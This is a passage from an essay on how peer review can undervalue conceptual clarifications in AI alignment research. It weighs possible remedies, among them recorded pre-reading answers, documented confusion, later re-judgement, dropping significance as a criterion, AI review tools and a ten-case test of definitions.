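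If the correlation between individual graders' scores ($\rho$) is 0.5, the average score of three graders has a reliability of 0.75. If the correlation for conceptual arguments were only 0.25, nine graders would be needed to reach the same reliability. Agreement on conceptual arguments would therefore be worth measuring before spending much on a benchmark for them. Even graders who agreed might share a bias against ideas that look obvious.

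A benchmark could partly avoid this problem by testing whether a model can rediscover a known idea. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2018, describe the state of the field to it, and check whether it comes up with the distinction between inner and outer alignment. Graders would know which idea to look for and wouldn't need to judge how impressive it was. But the result would depend heavily on how much the description hinted at the answer, and the test would reward only ideas that people have already found and valued.

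AI also changes what a reviewer can infer from a well-written paper. Lazar says AI systems can already "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper". Suppose one in three neat, obvious-sounding submissions contains a real clarification, and AI then quadruples the number of empty ones. There would be eight empty papers for every real clarification instead of two, so the share worth publishing would fall from a third to a ninth. Even a reviewer with no hindsight bias should then be more suspicious of every such paper, including the good ones.

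## Review rules that could credit reduced confusion

If reviewers undervalue clarifications, a better review form might help, but only if it addresses the step that goes wrong. For example, correcting a reviewer's memory of what she used to know (step 2) won't help a paper that she rejects for vague definitions. Nobody seems to have tried any of the rules below on conceptual papers, so the evidence for them comes from related tasks.

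### Asking whether the point was obvious beforehand

The easiest rule to adopt would add the question from the 2008 statement to the review form: was this obvious to you before you read the paper? It targets step 2, the gap between how obvious an idea feels after reading and how obvious it was beforehand.

Asking reviewers whether they had already thought of a paper's idea probably wouldn't work. Fischhoff and Beyth's participants misremembered even estimates they had written down, and a reviewer would be trying to remember a thought she may never have had. The question is also similar to a warning about hindsight, and warnings didn't help Mandel's mock jurors. A reviewer who wants to reject the paper or look well informed can falsely answer yes, and nobody can check.

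A better version would ask the reviewer where she had written, said or read the idea. If she names a paper, the editor can check it. If she can't, she may reconsider, or the editor can ignore her claim that she already knew the idea. This is a little unfair to reviewers who did know it but can't prove it, so a missing reference shouldn't count as proof that the idea is new. Even if one specialist did know the idea, the paper's other readers may not have.

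### Recording an answer before reading

An editor could first send the reviewer only the paper's question and half a page of background. The reviewer would spend ten minutes writing down her answer and her confidence in it, and then receive the paper. The editor would later see her answer next to her review. This also addresses step 2, but with a judgement made before reading the paper instead of a memory of one. It would produce evidence on step 3 too, because a journal could compare the scores given by reviewers who had found the idea with those given by reviewers who hadn't.

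Writing an answer first may not change how obvious the idea feels to a reviewer. When Lunney and Johnson's students wrote down their own toothbrush designs first, the patented one looked, if anything, more obvious to them. The written record is probably more useful than the act of writing it, because the editor can see the conflict if a reviewer leaves the answer box blank and then writes that anyone could have thought of the idea.

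One paper's reviewers can't show much, though. If a fraction $p$ of specialists would have found the idea, three independent reviewers all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^3$$

If half of all specialists would have found the clarification, three specialists would still all miss it one time in eight. By the usual 5% standard, three misses can't rule out any value of $p$ up to about 63%. The answers from a hundred papers would show how often reviewers who call a clarification obvious had been able to produce it, which is the main thing step 2 leaves unknown.

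The person writing the question can give the answer away or make the question too vague for anyone to answer. Authors would have a reason to keep it vague. An editor, or an AI system that has read the paper, could write a series of questions, each more specific than the last. For the distinction between inner and outer alignment, the reviewer might first see "How could a trained system end up doing harm?" and then "How could it do harm if the reward was right?" The number of questions she needs before she reaches the idea would be a rough measure of how obvious it was.

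Reviewers can also cheat by looking up the paper, or may have read it already. The Alignment Journal's policies make this likely, because MacKinlay and colleagues require authors to post a public preprint, and the journal's website shows the abstracts of papers under review so that researchers can volunteer to review them. Somebody who volunteers because the abstract interested her can no longer record what she would have said without it. This is a trade-off, because interested reviewers probably read more carefully.

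### What forecasts of research results have shown

Economists have more experience with recording predictions. In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued that researchers should routinely collect forecasts of their results before releasing them. One reason was that a result is harder to call obvious in hindsight if experts are on record as expecting something else. They also hoped that forecasts would help studies that find no effect, which journals tend to reject, because such a result is more interesting if experts had predicted an effect. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which opened in 2020, lets researchers post a description of a study and collect predictions of its results.

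The forecasts are informative. In an earlier experiment, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull task under 15 incentives. The average forecast was closer to the results than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better than others. DellaVigna and Vivalt later analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a fairly good guide. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

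If reviewers are like these forecasters, a reviewer's confidence that she would have predicted a result is weak evidence that she would have, however senior she is. Since individual forecasts are so much less accurate than the average forecast, an editor who wants to know what the field expected should ask a panel of researchers rather than the paper's three reviewers.

However, knowing the forecasts may not lead reviewers to reward surprise. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues gave economists descriptions of studies that differed in whether they had found an effect. The economists thought the studies that found no effect were less publishable and less important, and the penalty was larger when the description included experts' forecast of a large effect. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt had hoped for the reverse. Perhaps the economists took the forecast as a sign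 that something had gone wrong with the study. Reviewers might similarly assume that a definition is mistaken if it conflicts with experts' recorded answers.

Nobody can forecast a definition without having thought of it, but people can forecast some of its consequences. Before Langosco and colleagues published, somebody could have asked machine-learning researchers where the CoinRun agent would go when the coin moved. Somebody could also have asked them, before Skalse and colleagues published their theorem on reward hacking, whether an agent free to behave in any way can exploit a nearly correct proxy. If most researchers had answered correctly, a reviewer would have better grounds for calling the work obvious.

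This rule won't work for a clarification that only reorganizes a subject. Authors could also ask experts twenty questions and report only the three that the experts got wrong, unless the rule makes authors publish the whole list in advance.

### Naming a plausible alternative

An editor could require each reviewer to describe a different view that a competent researcher might have held and explain why the paper's view is better. For the distinction between inner and outer alignment, the alternative might be DeepMind's 2017 scheme, which groups the coin agent with agents that stop working in unfamiliar surroundings.

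This rule also targets step 2 and has some direct support, since Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias by having people explain how a study could have come out the other way. But the technique can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to list two. This is probably because ten were hard to think of, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the event had been inevitable.

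A reviewer may struggle to think of even one alternative to a good distinction, because once she understands it, treating the two things as one again seems perverse. The rule could therefore make the best clarifications look more obvious. Even when it works, it may overcorrect, as Hedden warns, by removing the part of a shift that was justified.

Authors could supply the alternatives instead, but they have an incentive to choose weak ones, and reviewers in a hurry would choose weak ones too. An editor could make the rule much harder to game by accepting only alternatives that someone has defended in print.

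### Showing the confusion in print

Journals could also require authors to document the confusion they claim to remove. In a short statement in the paper, authors would quote earlier work in which competent people conflate two things or use a term in conflicting ways, and explain what went wrong as a result. Gettier did this when he cited definitions by Chisholm and Ayer. Of the rules aimed at step 2, this one depends least on memory, because the passages were in print before the reviewer saw the paper. It would also help editors recognize relabelling, since authors who had only renamed something everybody understood would have no such errors to quote.

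The evidence for this rule is indirect. US courts use similar records of what people in a field failed to do, but such records didn't remove hindsight bias in Mandel's mock jurors. Gettier's success is only one case, and he had other advantages. Still, a reviewer who learns what the confusion was can at least judge whether it mattered. Soares admitted that MIRI's papers hadn't explained the confusion well.

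An author who searches long enough will find careless sentences about almost anything, and AI systems make such searches easy. Suppose nobody in a field is confused about some distinction, but 1% of the passages that mention it are badly worded. In 400 passages there would be about four bad ones, and an author who needed two would find them about 91% of the time.

A stricter rule would require the author to choose the sample in advance. The author might take the twenty most cited papers that use a term and report how many blur the distinction, quoting them so that reviewers can check. Three out of twenty would be weak evidence of confusion, and fifteen would be strong evidence.

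Authors could still read the passages uncharitably. Bostrom's paragraph about paperclips, for instance, fits either kind of failure, and he may have seen the difference but not needed to mention it. The rule also puts work on new questions at a disadvantage, because nobody has yet written anything confused about them. It makes more sense for a journal to invite evidence of earlier errors than to require it from every conceptual paper, which would exclude some of the most original ones.

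### Judging again later

All of these rules are meant to improve the first judgement. Another option is to judge the work again once people know what became of the idea. This addresses step 4, whether the work ends up with the credit it deserves, and it can help even if reviewers keep making the same mistakes.

Every winter, members of the forum LessWrong nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them, and vote on which were the best. The site has used a system in which each additional vote for the same post uses up more of a member's points, so that people spread their votes across posts. Computer science conferences similarly give test-of-time awards, usually to papers about ten years old.

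Conceptual work that had a poor start has sometimes won recognition later. The paper that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which committees had rejected several times, shared the first Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 1993. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's paper on selfish behaviour in networks, which had appeared at one of the less prestigious conferences, shared the prize in 2012. These cases don't show how often late recognition happens, since a paper that nobody took up wouldn't win a prize.

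It isn't clear that a second judgement by the same people adds much. Many of the same members vote both times, and a popular post may do well in the review because more people remember it. Traders do expect the review to be much more selective than the first vote. A prediction market linked from Hubinger's popular essay on why alignment remains hard gives the essay a 25% chance of finishing in the year's top fifty.

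Later judges also know which ideas succeeded, so they may overrate a lucky author or underrate an idea that everybody now uses. Asking them what they have done with the idea, rather than how impressive it was, would help. But authors can campaign for votes, and their friends can say they found a post useful.

Prizes go to few people and come too late to help a researcher who needs a job in two years. A journal could make the second judgement more informative by taking a random sample of its submissions after three years, including rejected ones, and asking researchers in the field which of them they had used. This would do little for the authors, but it would show whether the journal had been undervaluing conceptual papers.

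### Dropping significance

Reviewers would have less opportunity to mark work down for seeming obvious if they didn't have to judge its importance, which addresses step 3. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) bases its rules on roughly this idea. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, acceptance depends on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The paper also has to communicate those findings clearly. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or claim less.

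TMLR's *Guidelines for reviewers* ask for a yes-or-no answer to each question, with an explanation. One question is whether at least some readers would want to know what the paper found, so a reviewer can't properly reject a distinction just because she already knew it. She can still answer that nobody would be interested, but she has to explain this in writing, and an editor can disagree by pointing to one group of researchers who would be.

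The question about evidence suits conceptual papers less well. A definition isn't a claim, and a reviewer used to experiments may not know what would count as convincing evidence for a distinction. The author could say what the distinction helps people do and argue for that, but a reviewer might still ask for an experiment.

Dropping significance as a criterion for acceptance also shifts the judgement of significance to certifications, which are marks of distinction for accepted papers. Under TMLR's *AE guide*, the editor handling a paper accepts it, accepts it with minor revisions or rejects it, and may separately recommend an accepted paper for a certification. If nearly every sound paper gets in, employers will pay less attention to acceptance and more to certifications. A clarification that looks obvious could then be published easily but still be undervalued because it never receives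 a certification.

There is some evidence that reviewers agree more easily about a paper's soundness than its importance. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review* (Krummel, 2026) reports a trial with 162 reviews in which reviewers scored a manuscript's quality and impact separately, and agreed more about quality. A journal that decides on quality alone should therefore make fewer arbitrary rejections. But reviewers could agree about quality because they share a bias, and a biologist's idea of rigour may not apply to a philosophical argument.

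The Alignment Journal chose not to follow TMLR here. MacKinlay and colleagues want each paper to be the best thing some alignment researchers could read now, not just useful to somebody one day. Reviewers therefore still judge a paper's value, but they judge its value to the readers who would gain most. This should protect a clarification even when the reviewer is one of the few people who had already worked it out.

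### Paying and naming reviewers

The Alignment Journal has other policies that might help. In a post about its planned features, the journal expected to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. It suggested a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page. An excellent review would earn double, each week before a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing a summary for readers would add $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would therefore earn $600.

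Paying reviewers might weaken step 3 by giving them time to check whether an idea was obvious. That requires looking at what people believed before, which an unpaid reviewer with six other papers won't do. But this schedule pays little for reviewing short conceptual papers. A three-page paper like Gettier's would earn its reviewer a base rate of $160, against $900 for a 40-page paper, although checking what people used to believe takes just as long. The speed bonus doesn't encourage that check either. On the other hand, an editor with a limited budget would have a reason to prefer short submissions. The journal noticed this effect and thought it could be appropriate, and it expects to adjust or scrap the payments if they cause problems.

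The summaries, which the journal first called reviewer abstracts, look more promising. One reviewer of each accepted paper describes its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and can sign the summary. The organizers tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. They told reviewers to avoid overall verdicts and to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak. A reviewer who followed these instructions couldn't call a result obvious without saying what people already knew.

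Two of the published examples show reviewers crediting unsurprising work. Abram Demski studied when an agent would have no reason to replace its own decision theory. His reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that readers might find the proofs anticlimactic and described the contribution as "conceptual clarification through formalization rather than surprising theorems". John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, who signed the 2008 statement, studied when large random neural networks behave like random functions. An anonymous reviewer called their main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but still useful. However, the organizers chose these examples to show the format at its best, and only from accepted papers.

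The policy's main weakness is that the journal plans to publish reviewers' names only when it accepts a paper, so a reviewer who gets a good paper rejected as obvious stays anonymous and writes nothing for the public. The organizers acknowledge that reviewers could still get good papers rejected unfairly. Reviewers also gain more from an acceptance, because only then can they publish a signed summary and earn the $300 for writing it. This could make them too generous to papers of every kind.

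The journal also plans awards, including one or two that it would decide in retrospect. It hopes the awards will let it set a modest standard for acceptance and still attract the best research. It acknowledges the drawback that editors would then confer most of the prestige through a "less transparent and less appealable process". If editors deny a paper an award because its clarifications seem obvious to them, its authors will have no review to answer.

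### What AI tools could do

AI systems could take over some of the checking, but current evidence suggests that they shouldn't decide how much a clarification is worth. In a post, the Alignment Journal summarizes a trial at the AAAI conference in which all 22,977 fully reviewed submissions received one AI review, without a score. Surveyed authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

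The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that they don't anchor on it. This keeps their opinions independent of the AI report, but they will have formed those opinions after reading the paper, when hindsight has already affected their judgment.

AI feedback on reviews could affect step 3. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language and points the paper had already answered, and privately sent the reviewers suggested changes. About 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised ones 89% of the time. A similar system could ask a reviewer who had written "this is well known" for a reference. She might supply one, withdraw the remark, or delete it without changing her score. Only a comparison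 of scores would show whether the tool had helped the paper.

AI could be especially useful for detecting relabelling. The Alignment Journal aims to use language models to find reviewers, partly because older software uses citations to determine which topics are related, so it misses the connection between groups of researchers who study the same thing in different words and never cite each other. A language model might match a new definition in alignment to an old one in economics and suggest an economist as a reviewer. The economist may recognize the idea at once. This would catch some empty papers, but an idea that is old in economics may still be new and useful to everyone in alignment.

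Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu proposed a larger change in 2025, in which the author and the reviewer each try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. The Alignment Journal thinks this holds more promise for factual disputes than for disputes about importance, which often depend on taste. The author and the reviewer can both quote an earlier paper when they disagree about whether it already made a distinction, so that dispute is closer to a factual one than a dispute about whether the distinction was easy to think of.

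### Testing a definition on ten cases

The most direct way to credit reduced confusion is to measure it. Suppose five reviewers classify ten AI failures before reading a paper, deciding in each case whether the designers trained the system on the wrong reward or the system learned the wrong goal from the right reward. They then read the paper's definitions and classify the same failures again.

To score their answers, the editor needs to know the right ones. Suppose someone built all ten systems for this purpose and found out which repair worked on each. If correcting the reward fixed a system, the reward had been wrong. If more varied training with the same reward fixed it, as it did for the coin agent, the system had learned the wrong goal.

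Accuracy is the share of the 50 answers that are right. Agreement is the share of pairs of reviewers who give the same answer. If $r$ of the five reviewers are right about a case, the agreement on that case is

$$\frac{r(r-1)+(5-r)(4-r)}{20}$$

which is 100% when all five are right or all five are wrong, 60% when they split four to one, and 40% when they split three to two. The table gives results for two different papers, one with a good definition and one with a bad one.

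| | Reviewers right, cases 1 to 10 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 58% | 56% |
| After the good definition | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 86% | 84% |
| After the bad definition | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 84% |

Before reading a definition, the reviewers do little better than tossing coins, which would give about 50% for both accuracy and agreement. The good definition raises both by 28 percentage points. If one of these reviewers then calls the distinction obvious, the editor can point out that the group got 21 of the 50 answers wrong without the definition.

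The bad definition raises agreement by the same amount but lowers accuracy by 8 points. The definition might be that a system has learned the wrong goal whenever the trouble starts only after training. This rule is easy to apply, so reviewers give the same answers. But a reward can be wrong from the beginning and cause no harm until the system finds a loophole that didn't exist in training. In cases 8, 9 and 10, the rule leads all five reviewers to the same wrong answer.

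Real conceptual disputes often have no answer key, so a journal could measure only agreement and would reward both of these papers equally. Agreement still has some value, because people who use a word the same way can at least find out that they are wrong. To credit accuracy, a journal would need cases where something outside the definition, such as which repair worked, settles the answer.

The test needs a control group that classifies the cases twice without reading the definition, because people may do better the second time simply from practice. The editor should choose the cases, since authors would choose ones that suit their definition. The test works only for definitions that sort things. It couldn't have measured the value of a new question, or of Gettier's counterexamples, which showed that a definition was wrong without providing a better one.

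### The case against new rules

Making reviewers more lenient risks letting in papers that only relabel existing ideas. Suppose a journal receives 100 conceptual papers, of which 20 contain a real clarification and 80 are empty. Its reviewers accept half of the good papers and a tenth of the empty ones, so it publishes 10 good papers and 8 empty ones. It then tells reviewers not to reject a paper for seeming obvious, and they accept 70% of the good papers and 30% of the empty ones. The journal now publishes 14 good papers and 24 empty ones. Four more good papers get the credit they deserve, but readers can no longer assume that a conceptual paper in the journal is probably worth their time. The good papers may also lose credit, because publication is now weaker evidence of quality.

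This objection applies most strongly to rules that lower the bar, such as dropping significance as a criterion. Recorded answers, documented errors and the ten-case test give reviewers more information, so they could help editors accept more good papers and fewer empty ones. But they also take time. ACL Rolling Review had about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. If each had three reviewers, and each reviewer spent an extra half hour recording an answer and naming an alternative, that would take 25,500 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

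Many journals don't have that time. Cook and Reuter (2026), in *Peer Review Week at JEB*, describe rising submissions and a limited pool of reviewers who are already short of time. In Turner (2026), *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, a scientist who had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal in six months reports that another journal rejected his paper because it had nobody to review it. An author whose paper gets no review is no better off than one whose reviewer finds it obvious. Some of the time might be better spent finding suitable reviewers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) moved to accepting papers all year partly because assigning all reviewers at once had made their availability matter more than their expertise.

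A rule that applies only to conceptual papers will make reviewers overvalue them if reviewers don't already undervalue them. Even if reviewers do undervalue them, nobody knows how large the correction should be. Someone also has to decide which papers count as conceptual, and authors will describe their work in whatever way gets the easier treatment. Nearly every paper would qualify under the broad definition in the 2008 statement.

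Most of these rules could apply to every paper, not only to clarifications. Reviewers can record a prediction about an experiment as easily as an answer to a conceptual question. If hindsight makes reviewers undervalue clarifications more than other work, a general rule should help clarifications more, without anyone having to label them. If it doesn't, the rule won't favour them unfairly.

A large conference could test such a rule by choosing at random which papers it applies to, as ICLR did with its AI feedback. It would compare acceptance rates with and without the rule, for both conceptual and other papers, and then check after a few years which papers people had used. To detect a change of ten percentage points in the acceptance rate of conceptual papers, it would need several hundred of them in each group. The Alignment Journal is the venue most likely to adopt such rules, but at its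 present size it would need many years to collect that many.
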